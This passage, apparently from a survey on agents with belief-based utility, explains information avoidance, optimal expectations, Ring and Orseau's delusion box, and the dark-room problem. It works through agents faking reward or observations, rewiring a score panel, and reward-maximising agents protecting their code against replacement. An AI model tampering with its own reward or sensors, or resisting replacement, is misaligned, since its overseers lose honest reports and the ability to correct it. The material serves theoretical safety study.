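The impossibility result still allows behavior much like the anxious patient's. With k = 10, this machine prefers the accurate gauge to no gauge when b is above about 0.69, and prefers no gauge when b is lower. This is possible because it never ranks the accurate gauge above all others. At b = 0.95, it expects 19.25 without a reading, 19.40 from the accurate gauge, and 19.51 from a gauge that never misses a leak but gives enough false alarms that a "leaking" reading lowers b only to 0.5. So the model can explain someone who prefers the full truth to no information when things look good, but not someone who always wants the more accurate of any two tests when things look good and avoids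 accurate tests when things look bad.

Their last example is a left-leaning newspaper reader. One paper reports everything that supports the left and leaves out a little of what supports the right, a second reports everything, and a third is biased towards the right in the same way. The reader ranks them in that order, however strongly they lean left at the start. The utility is again set to 0 when the reader is certain either way. If the reader prefers the left-wing paper to the complete one, the utility must be above 0 for beliefs close to certainty that the left is correct. If they prefer the complete paper to the right-wing one, the utility must be below 0 at the belief they hold when the right-wing paper leaves them uncertain. But for a reader who starts out nearly certain that the left is correct, that belief is also close to certainty, so the utility there would have to be both above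 and below 0. The ranking seems plausible because a more biased paper supports the reader's side more often, but a Bayesian reader also finds each supporting report less convincing.

Eliaz and Spiegler still think people avoid information because they fear what it might imply, and they discuss three ways to repair the model. The first is to drop expected utility over beliefs. They object that any particular replacement would be hard to justify, because Bayes' rule turns a simple rule about lotteries over beliefs into a complicated one about sources of evidence.

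A second option is to let utility depend on the earlier belief as well as the later one, so that an agent could dislike changing its mind. This removes the obstacle in the proofs about the patient and the reader. But the earlier belief also replaced one before it, so it is unclear how many past beliefs to include. And since an agent makes each choice from one starting belief, we could not infer from any choice how it compares results across different starting beliefs.

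The third repair, which they favour, is to drop Bayesian updating. In their example, an agent treats every source as perfectly accurate. A gauge might show "sound" for every sound tank and for half of leaking tanks, and so show "sound" with probability 0.8. After that reading, a Bayesian machine would raise b only to 0.75, but a machine that trusts the gauge completely becomes certain the tank is sound. Its average later belief is 0.8, up from 0.6 now, so even a machine with comfort kb now prefers the biased gauge for comfort. If it acts on the readings, it gets 7.6 from the tank on average, less than the 8 it could have had by patching without looking. Once k exceeds 8, the extra comfort gives the machine more total utility from the biased gauge than from an accurate one, even though the accurate gauge would get it 9.2 from the tank.

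### Agents that choose what to believe

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, study the more direct route, in which an agent's beliefs are themselves the object of choice. At each time t, the agent's happiness is the utility it expects over its whole life, according to its own probabilities. Its well-being is the average of this happiness over all T periods, according to the true probabilities:

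W = E[(1/T) · Σ Êₜ(U)], summed over all periods t

Here Êₜ is an expectation under the agent's own beliefs at time t, and E is an expectation under the true probabilities. Optimal beliefs maximize W. An unconscious process sets them once, at the start. After that, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that is best according to its beliefs, without knowing that they are biased. It never gives an impossible event a positive probability, so it can be sure that its lottery ticket will win, but it can't believe that it will win without a ticket.

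The agent must also act on the same beliefs that it enjoys. People can't take pleasure in expecting to be rich while they save as though they will be poor. Optimism therefore has a cost, but Brunnermeier and Parker argue that a small amount of it usually costs very little. Suppose an agent wants its effort a and a random quantity, luck, to add up to 10, and effort is unpleasant. Its utility is

U = −(10 − a − luck)² − a²

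Luck averages 0 and has variance 1, so the best effort is 5 and the expected utility is −51. Now let the agent believe that luck averages m, with the same variance. It chooses a = (10 − m)/2, and a little algebra gives

what it expects: −51 + 10m − m²/2

what it gets on average: −51 − m²/2

If m is 0.1, anticipation improves by 0.995 while the actual result worsens by 0.005. The gain is roughly proportional to m and the loss is proportional to m², which economists call first-order and second-order effects. The same thing happens in most problems where the agent can adjust its action smoothly, because the curve of expected utility against effort is flat at its highest point, so a small error in effort makes almost no difference. If anticipation and results count equally, the best m is 5, and the agent makes half the effort it should.

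Only the harm from poor decisions keeps the agent from believing whatever it likes. In an example from *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations*, an agent without this restraint would be certain that luck would supply the whole 10, so it would make no effort and expect a perfect score of 0, but its actual score would average −101.

The belief an agent finds comfortable can depend on what it plans to do. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors trade a risky asset that does well with probability 0.75. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of them believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent believe it is 0.38 and bet against it. Each group overestimates how well its own investment will do. Such investors will also buy an asset that loses money on average if it gives them a small chance of a very large gain to look forward to.

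A common defence of accurate beliefs is that they lead to the best results. Brunnermeier and Parker accept this about actions, since in their main model, when a bias changes how someone acts, the change lowers well-being. They reply that a person who cares about the future also enjoys or dreads it now, so results are only part of what matters. But their model limits a belief only through the actions that depend on it. *Wishful Thinking* instead penalises the belief itself, and the penalty grows as the belief assigns less probability to the truth. This limits how inaccurate a belief can become even when no action depends on it.

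### What an agent needs to profit from self-delusion

If a machine updates by Bayes' rule and remembers faking the gauge, b stays at 0.6. To change b, it needs a method other than honest updating, such as writing a new value into memory or interpreting readings with a bias. It must also lose track of the change, because if it remembers replacing a "leaking" result, it can work out that the tank leaks. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents avoid this problem because they don't know that their beliefs are biased.

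The false belief must also bring more comfort than it costs in bad decisions. Suppose comfort is k√b with k = 5, which is too little to make an honest machine avoid the gauge, and the machine can set b to any value before it collects the comfort:

| What the machine does | Tank | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't read, sets b to 1, leaves the tank alone | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Doesn't read, keeps b at 0.6, patches | 8 | 3.87 | 11.87 |
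| Reads and keeps the resulting belief | 9.2 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Reads, then changes b from 0 to just under 0.8 if the tank leaks | 9.2 | 4.79 | 13.99 |
| Lets the relay look after the tank, sets b to 1 | 9.2 | 5 | 14.2 |

The crudest delusion is the worst option, because the machine neglects a tank that may be leaking. It does much better if it reads the gauge first and, when the news is bad, raises b from 0 to just under 0.8. This adds comfort without changing what the machine does, because it will patch the tank at any b below 0.8. A machine that can edit its beliefs in this way has no reason to avoid evidence. With the relay, even complete delusion does no harm, because the machine's belief no longer controls the patching. Engineers could create the same separation by accident if they built a program that used one estimate to choose its actions and another to compute its score.

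Curvature explains why an agent avoids evidence, but an agent that can edit its beliefs has an incentive to do so whenever it scores some other belief more highly than its current one. The machine with comfort kb reads the gauge at every value of k, so engineers who tested it only by offering readings would find nothing wrong. With the relay controlling the tank, the machine would still gain 0.4k by setting b to 1.

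## The delusion box

An agent that can't rewrite its own beliefs may still be able to fake what reaches its sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered four agents with equal powers of learning and planning but different utility functions, and gave each one complete control over its own observations. They concluded that three of the four would use this control to fake a high score, while the fourth, which seeks knowledge, would not.

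### An ideal agent

All four agents are variations on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and outputs observations. Every possible program starts as a candidate, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced a different observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining programs. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal, but also that no computer could run it. Ring and Orseau accept this because they want to know the limits of what agents can do, and only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

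Write ρ(o | ha) for the probability that the agent gives to observation o after history h and action a. The agent calculates the value of an action, and of a history, as follows:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all observations o

v(h) = w · u(h) + max over a of v(ha)

The first line averages over what the agent might observe next. The second adds the utility of the history so far to the value of the best next action. The weight w sets how much utility counts at each distance into the future. The agent takes the action with the highest value, breaking ties by a fixed order. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments hold for any ρ, so they don't depend on AIXI's way of weighting programs by length.

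### The box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The box applies a function d to each observation oᵉ that the inner environment sends, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent writes d itself. Each of its actions combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run at that step. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent could program it to alter part of a camera image or replace the whole image with one of the agent's choosing. The delusion function in Everitt and Hutter's chess example distorts only the reward, while this box can distort the whole observation.

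The word "delusion" is a little misleading, because an agent that remembers writing the program isn't deceived by it. If the agent uses the box, that is because its utility function gives the observation a high score regardless of its source.

The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

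The four agents differ in their utility functions and in which future steps they count:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
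| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once. In the last row, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that fit the history so far. It falls whenever an observation rules some of them out, so an agent that minimises it looks for observations that rule out as many environments as possible.

### Who uses the box

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. Only doubt about whether the box exists could hold it back. Let P(DB) be the probability that it exists, and r̄ the average reward per step that the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Then

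v(use the box) > P(DB) · 1

v(leave it alone) < P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The first line gives the agent no credit for any reward it might get if there is no box. The second assumes that the agent would get perfect reward in every environment without one. Both assumptions favour leaving the box alone, so the agent will certainly use it by the time the first right-hand side exceeds the second:

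P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent, because the box adds less. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement, would not avoid the box either, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own utility function.

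Statement 2 says the same of the goal-seeking agent. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is for its camera to show a parcel on a certain doorstep for three frames. Delivering the parcel takes ten steps, but the robot could use the box to fake the three frames directly. Since each step halves the value of success, faking is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻³ and delivering is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The robot therefore fakes the frames if

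P(DB) > 2³⁻¹⁰ = 1/128

or about 0.8 per cent. The general formula replaces 3 with the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and 10 with the number of steps the real task takes. The threshold is this low mainly because the agent is so impatient. If success lost only 1 per cent of its value with each step, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or about 93 per cent.

Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so if the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the agent needs about n errors to identify it 1. Suppose the environments that contain a box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, while the true environment has one of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent needs about three errors to become convinced that there is a box, but about a hundred to learn which environment it is in. Long before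 then, it can program the box to send endless zeros and never make another error.

The same inequality gives the opposite result in Statement 4. If the knowledge-seeking agent fills its history with output from its own program, that history will fit every environment with a box, so ρ(h) can't fall below 1/8. The agent can push ρ(h) towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by observing the inner environment. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it prefers to observe. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, Orseau explains that an agent can't put new knowledge into its environment because it already knows whatever it would put there.

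Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will not "consistently" use the box, so it may still try it. Their argument concerns an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, although ρ still determines its utility. They expect an agent that has to learn the environment to behave similarly.

### What a deluded agent can still see

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward. The rest of the observation can pass through the box unchanged, so the agent still sees the world and can reason about it as well as before. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace the whole observation, because any real information might surprise it, so it no longer sees the world. The goal-seeking agent also has to replace its observations, because its goal depends on them, but the delivery robot needs only three false frames. After those it could look at the world again, although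 it would have nothing left to gain.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent's use of the box to human drug use, but consider the two blinded agents closer to the human case, since the reinforcement-learning agent keeps all of its ability to think and take in information. The rats that gave wireheading its name also kept a good deal of this ability. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the original finding, and Olds describes how it came about in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. He gave a rat half a second of stimulation each time it entered one corner of an enclosure, and it kept coming back. Rats that could stimulate themselves with a lever pressed it more than twice a second if the electrode was in one of the most effective places.

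Rats that had learned a maze for this reward ran it without mistakes a full day after their last stimulation. This was evidence against some colleagues' suspicion that the current merely excited the rats, or caused an itch that the next press relieved. The rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, tolerating four times as much shock as a hungry rat will accept to reach food. In another test, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, just enough to keep them healthy. When the experimenters offered brain stimulation in the same box, the rats almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't stepped in.

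Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to these rat experiments, but only for the reinforcement-learning agent. Both the rat and that agent act to raise their reward directly. The other three agents have no reward signal, so applying "wireheading" to them extends the term's meaning.

### Rewiring the panel

The panel serves as a delusion box for the machine that guards the tank. The machine can rewire the panel, but doing so disables the gauge. If the machine's utility is the number on the panel, it rewires the panel, because that gives a utility of 10, while reading the gauge and acting on it gives 9.2 on average.

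A machine with world-based utility leaves the panel alone, since without the gauge it could get only 8.

Once the panel shows 10 regardless, the observation-based machine has no reason to prefer patching the tank to leaving it alone. Under Ring and Orseau's rule for ties, it takes whichever action comes first in its list. The tank's owner gets 8 on average if the machine patches the tank and 6 if it doesn't.

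Even a little doubt about the rewiring changes this. Suppose it works with probability P, and that a failed attempt leaves the panel honest but still disables the gauge. After trying to rewire, the machine should patch the tank in case the attempt failed. It can then expect

10P + 8(1 − P) = 8 + 2P

which exceeds 9.2 once P is above 0.6. (With r̄ = 0.92, Ring and Orseau's formula guarantees rewiring only above about 93 per cent, because it assumes the worst about a failed attempt.) A machine that is 99 per cent sure of its rewiring will therefore still patch the tank, while one that is completely sure won't care either way.

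The gauge's connection to the panel can also test Everitt and colleagues' point about shared sensors. With a weaker fake that adds 1 to the true score, the result depends on whether rewiring disables the gauge. If it does, the machine gets 8 + 1 = 9 by rewiring and 9.2 by leaving the panel alone, so it doesn't rewire. If the gauge keeps working, the machine gets 9.2 + 1 = 10.2 by rewiring, so it rewires. The need for information protects the panel against the weaker fake but not against the full one, because a machine that is sure of seeing 10 doesn't need to know anything about the tank.

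Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which an agent gets reward for diamonds that it sees in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. With only fakes in view, it can still find the way from memory if the grid never changes, but in a changing world it would have more reason to keep part of its view clear.

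### When the agent has something to lose

*AIXIjs* (2017) presents software that runs small agents modelled on AIXI, and one of its demonstrations includes a form of delusion box. The agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it modify its own sensors so that every later observation brings a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent can plan six steps ahead, and it searches normally until the second tile is within that range, then goes straight to it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward. The demonstration is better as an illustration than as a test, because such a large reward left little doubt about the result.

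The agent in the demonstration could safely lose interest because nothing in the grid could take its reward away. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop this assumption. They place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, and an outside device runs whatever code is there. Each action now has a third part, which proposes the code to run next, and each observation includes the current code. The agent is mortal in the sense that another program can replace it.

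For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its code is the same as at the start, and 0 otherwise. This agent has some reason to explore, because it has to know about dangers to avoid them. But in some environments it will stop exploring (Statement 5). One example is an environment that erases the agent for one step whenever it takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to being in such an environment, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

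Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. The conditions are these:

- Only one other program can replace the agent, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to send 0.
- The agent can fake its reward and still receive all the information that the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

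The agent has the box send a reward of 1 as long as the agent's code is intact. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. These rewards match the survival agent's utility function, and the two agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

Statement 6 gives a reason to doubt that an agent with perfect reward is harmless. The agent no longer cares about its task, but it does care about anything that could end its supply of reward, and it can still see the world well enough to act against such threats. It also differs from the rats, which nearly starved at the lever, because an agent that maximised its reward over a long future would eat enough to keep pressing.

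The equivalence is exact only because the simpleton is the only alternative. Suppose someone could replace the agent's code with a tidier version that also set the reward to 1 forever. The survival agent would resist, since its utility depends on keeping the original code. The reinforcement-learning agent would accept the change, because the reward would continue. In general, the reinforcement-learning agent protects its code only as far as its reward depends on that code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a related worry, that a highly intelligent agent might change its own goal to something trivial and then strive only to survive.

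Ring and Orseau are less certain about the goal-seeking agent. They suggest it may first look for a safe state in which it can use the box for long enough, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may instead pursue the real goal, unless that looks more dangerous than using the box.

The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma". In their example, the agent might be replaced by a simpleton that passes all observations through unaltered, and this would lead to many wrong predictions, so the agent has reason to protect its code. To do this it has to learn about threats, but anything it learns from the world may surprise it and lower its score.

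Suppose, for illustration, that a blind agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing its code at each step, and that it scores almost nothing afterwards. It can expect about 100 correct predictions. If it looks at the world on every fifth step and is wrong each time, it averages 0.8 correct predictions per step until it loses its code, so looking raises its expected total only if it cuts the danger below 0.8 per cent per step. This assumes that the agent plans far into the future. If it plans only 10 steps ahead, it can expect about 9.6 correct predictions by staying blind and at most 8 by looking, even if looking removes the danger completely, so it stays blind.

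The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because the simpleton wouldn't choose its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but according to Statement 7, it can't be reduced to a survival agent. They argue this using a similar agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If that agent loses its code, it receives only zeros, which it can predict, so it has to survive to keep scoring. But it also has to explore, because if it only stays safe, it will soon be able to predict its observations and will stop scoring.

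### How firm the results are

Hibbard notes that the arguments for the first three statements look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau acknowledge this and use the words "statements" and "arguments" instead of "theorems" and "proofs". Statements 4, 6 and 7 concern agents that already know their environment, so the results for agents that have to learn it depend on the expectation that those agents will come to behave the same way. Later work supports this expectation for the knowledge-seeking agent. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) cites a proof that such agents come to act optimally, by their own measure, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

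Everitt and colleagues make the weaker claim that the reinforcement-learning agent "may" have an incentive to tamper with its inputs. Their cause-and-effect diagrams can show that an agent lacks an incentive but not that it has one. Whether it has one depends on the numbers, as the weaker fake on the tank's panel illustrates.

Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as the argument requires. This matters most for the prediction-seeking agent. An environment with an unused box produces the same observations as one without a box, so the agent can't tell them apart just by watching, however many errors it makes. It has to try actions that reprogram the box. It might do so by accident, since it doesn't know at first that part of each action controls the box.

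Exploration isn't guaranteed either. *AIXIjs* describes an agent that starts out almost certain that the squares around it are traps. It loses 1 point per step by waiting and would lose 5 per step forever in a trap, so it stays in its corner for the whole run and never discovers that there are no traps. An agent with the wrong initial beliefs could fail to find a delusion box in the same way.

For an agent that has thought of the possibility, however, the assumption is fairly mild. Suppose that it plans 100 steps ahead, that honest work brings 0.9 per step, and that a single step is enough to find out whether the box works. If it does, the agent collects 100. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step and collects 99 × 0.9 = 89.1. Trying the box beats the 90 it would get from honest work if

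100P + 89.1(1 − P) > 90

which holds once P exceeds about 8 per cent. If honest work brings only 0.5 per step, 1 per cent is enough. An agent that looks far ahead will therefore test a suspected shortcut long before it reaches the confidence of 91 or 67 per cent that the original formula requires.

### What "behaves as designed" means

Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four that behaves as designed, and that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. It behaves as designed in the narrow sense that it can raise its score only by learning about the inner environment, which is what its designers want it to do. The other three can raise their scores without doing what their designers intended.

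However, Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument requires a box that can't generate random observations. Orseau acknowledges in the MIRI interview that the 2011 agent might watch the noise on a detuned television forever.

The agent's utility is not world-based either, since −ρ(h) depends on how many possible environments the agent has ruled out, and not on whether the true one is in a good state. The tank shows what this means for an owner. The table gives the average result of each plan for the tank, for the panel, and for a machine whose utility is −ρ(h), counting the gauge reading and the number on the panel as its observations:

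| Plan | Tank | Panel | −ρ(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the gauge, then choose the action that suits the tank | 9.2 | 9.2 | −0.52 |
| Read the gauge, then leave the tank alone in any case | 6 | 6 | −0.52 |
| Patch without reading | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Leave alone without reading | 6 | 6 | −0.52 |
| Rewire, then patch | 8 | 10 | −1 |
| Rewire, then leave alone | 6 | 10 | −1 |

The observation has probability 0.6 or 0.4, so the average of ρ(h) is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which gives the figure of −0.52. The knowledge-seeking machine never rewires, because it would learn nothing from a panel that always shows 10. But it ranks the best plan for the tank no higher than two plans that let a leaking tank keep leaking. It also ranks leaving the tank alone above patching it without a reading, because a patched tank always shows 8, while a neglected one shows 10 or 0, from which the machine learns whether it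 leaked.

An owner who wanted the tank looked after would do better with a crude machine that always patches it. Hibbard calls the knowledge-seeker's utility function very specialised, and warns that such an agent is still prone to unintended harmful actions that serve its goal. For example, a machine built to learn about leaks might drill holes to study them.

The agent could still be useful to someone who wants a good model of an environment and supplies the goal separately. In one example, Hibbard suggests using −ρ(h) as a temporary utility function while an agent learns how its environment works. After a set number of steps, the agent would switch to the utility function its designers want it to pursue.

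## Rewards for certainty and rewards for learning

Many engineers build robots that earn reward for gaining information while they pursue other goals. A common design rewards the robot for being certain about something, such as its own position. This differs from rewarding it for learning, because a robot can become certain without learning anything.

### Reward for being sure

Engineers call the loop of hidden states, actions and observations a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its reward r(s, a) depends on the state and the action. A planner that can't see the state uses the reward it expects under its belief b:

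ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a), summed over all states s

For any given action, this formula is a straight line in b, so evidence is worth something only if it improves later actions. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) let the designer replace the formula with any function of the belief, which gives the robot a belief-based utility. Their examples include surveillance, which never ends, and finding a hidden object, which a robot can do without seeing it by checking every place but one. They acknowledge the argument that information is always a means to something else. But designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, because they can't foresee what the robot will discover.

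A common choice is negative entropy. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a belief in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) · log₂ b(s), summed over all states s

With n possible states, the robot's reward is log₂ n − H(b), where H(b) is the entropy of its belief b. The reward is 0 when all states are equally likely and highest when the robot is certain of one. The function is convex, so evidence raises the reward on average. Araya-López and colleagues proved that the best total reward over many steps is then convex too, so existing planning methods can handle such rewards with fairly small changes.

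Robots use rewards of this kind to work out where they are, or to map a building while tracking their own position in it. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman, 2023) presents a faster way to compute these rewards. A robot often represents its belief as a large set of weighted samples, and the usual estimates of entropy take time proportional to the square of the number of samples. The method uses upper and lower bounds that are faster to compute, and tightens them only until it is clear which action is best.

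In *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement*, Lauri, Pajarinen and Peters (2019) plan for teams of robots that can't communicate while they work. The reward depends on the belief the team would have if it pooled its observations, so no robot can calculate the reward during the job.

### Two ways to become certain

The machine that guards the tank starts out 60 per cent sure that the tank is sound. With two possible states, sound or leaking, its reward is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits. Reading the accurate gauge would make it certain whether the tank is sound and raise its reward to 1 bit. Drilling a hole in the tank would also raise its reward to 1 bit, because the machine would then be certain that the tank leaks.

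The two steps of Bayesian updating, prediction and revision, separate these cases. The expected rise in certainty is

[H(b) − H(predicted)] + [H(predicted) − Σ P(o) · H(bₒ)], summed over all observations o

The left bracket is the certainty the agent gains by making the world more predictable. The right bracket is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects to learn by looking.

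| Action | Expected reward | Certainty from changing the tank | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the 80 per cent gauge | 0.297 | 0 | 0.268 |
| Read the accurate gauge | 1 | 0 | 0.971 |
| Drill a hole | 1 | 0.971 | 0 |

If the machine has only the 80 per cent gauge, it prefers to drill. A robot rewarded for knowing its position could similarly drive into a corner that it would reach from any starting point. The designer can subtract a penalty for damage, but has to anticipate the damage.

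The term "information gain" can hide the problem. Zhitnikov and colleagues use it for the difference in entropy between one belief and the next, which is the sum of the two brackets. By that measure, drilling a hole counts as gaining as much information as reading the gauge.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem in theories of the brain. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ P(o | m), where m is the organism's model of the world, and free energy is an upper bound on surprise that the organism can compute. Critics object that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising.

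Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in a dialogue, *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. Friston replies that an organism minimises its average surprise given its model, whereas the critics have in mind H(o), the variability of the observations themselves, which a dark room minimises. An agent that expects a rich environment will find the dark room surprising and leave.

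Suppose an agent expects darkness 1 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among 16 lit scenes. Each moment of darkness carries 6.6 bits of surprise and each lit scene only 4.0, so the agent leaves the dark room. But if it learns from its time there to expect darkness 99 per cent of the time, darkness carries only about 0.01 bits and the agent has no reason to leave. Friston's reply therefore works only if experience can't easily overturn the agent's expectations.

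Thornton, the information theorist in the dialogue, complains that one can choose the expectations to fit any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium, all minimising surprise, that see a blob of pink:

- One expects solid objects in ordinary light, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view.
- One expects images made entirely of blobs, and does nothing.
- One expects texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
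- One understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Clark and Friston answer that selection would favour some of these robots over others. Friston also points out that some animals do live in caves. The appeal to selection is reasonable for animals, whose ancestors had to survive, but for a robot, its designer does the selecting.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, say that some predictions about the body's needs are innate and have high precision, meaning that the organism gives them great weight. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a nutrition drip and a thermostat. The room meets all those predictions, but people would still want to leave. If the agent also predicts hikes and visits to friends, they argue, those predictions are desires under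 another name. They add that people often predict things they don't want. For example, someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, and the prediction doesn't make them drink more.

The mathematics supports Sun and Firestone here. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that any objective can be recast as minimising surprise if the agent's preferences specify the best outcomes. If P(o | m) is proportional to 2 to the power u(o), the surprise equals a constant minus u(o), so minimising surprise is the same as maximising u, an observation-based utility. A machine that "expects" its panel to show 10 in this sense has a reason to rewire the panel.

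### Does information gain solve the problem?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer another way out of the dark room. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long future should reduce its uncertainty now, even if exploring is surprising at first. It does this by minimising expected free energy, which has several versions. A common one is

G(a) = Σ P(o | a) · [−log₂ C(o)] − IG(a), summed over all observations o

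Here C(o) is a probability that represents how much the agent prefers observation o, and IG(a) is the expected information gain:

IG(a) = Σ P(o | a) · Σ P(s | o, a) · log₂ [P(s | o, a) / P(s | a)], summed over all observations o and states s

This equals the right-hand bracketed term above, so it gives no credit for drilling a hole. It is 0 in a dark room that the agent already understands.

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. But the agent still needs preferences. Suppose C(o) is the agent's forecast, P(o | a). The first part of G is then the entropy of the coming observation, and subtracting the information gain leaves only sensor noise. For the accurate gauge this gives 0.971 − 0.971 = 0, and for the dark room 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other. For the 80 per cent gauge it gives 0.990 − 0.268 = 0.722,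 so the agent would choose the dark room over this gauge.

The agent reliably leaves the dark room only if C differs from its forecast. If C gives every observation the same probability, the first part of G is constant and the agent only seeks information, but somebody has to choose that C too. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) likewise finds that the behaviour with the lowest free energy depends on whether the modeller gives the agent preferences. So the replies explain how an agent could leave the room, but they rely on preferences that come from evolution or a designer.

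### Addiction to noise

An agent that seeks surprise has the opposite problem. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) uses the example of a television showing white noise. Every frame is extremely improbable, so each one is very surprising, but after a while the frames hardly change the viewer's beliefs.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is −ρ(h), might therefore watch such a television forever. As *AIXIjs* explains, seeking improbable observations works in deterministic environments, where each candidate environment predicts a single observation and an improbable one always rules out some candidates. If a display beside the tank showed a random number from 1 to 256, reading it would bring the agent a utility of −1/256 (about −0.004), while reading the gauge would bring −0.52 on average. The agent would therefore prefer the display, although the numbers contain no information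 about the tank.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding the agent for information about which environment it is in. Let w(ν) be the probability it gives to environment ν, let ν(o | a) be that environment's forecast, and let ξ(o | a) be the average of all the forecasts, weighted by w. The agent's expected information gain from action a is

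Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(o | a) · log₂ [ν(o | a) / ξ(o | a)], summed over all environments ν and observations o

If the display is random in every candidate environment, each assigns every number a probability of 1/256. The ratio is then always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent gains nothing by watching. The agent can learn from noise only while the candidates assign it different probabilities. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90 per cent of the time. The first toss gives about 0.15 bits of information about the coin, and all the tosses together can't give more than 1 bit, which is the agent's initial uncertainty. If the coin is fair, though, each toss continues to carry a full bit of surprise, however many tosses the agent has seen.

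Orseau and colleagues show that their knowledge-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could never escape. In the MIRI interview, Orseau contrasts it with an agent whose only goal is to predict its future. That agent might jump into a trap because every observation there would be the same, and so easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent places no value on the trap because it would learn nothing there.

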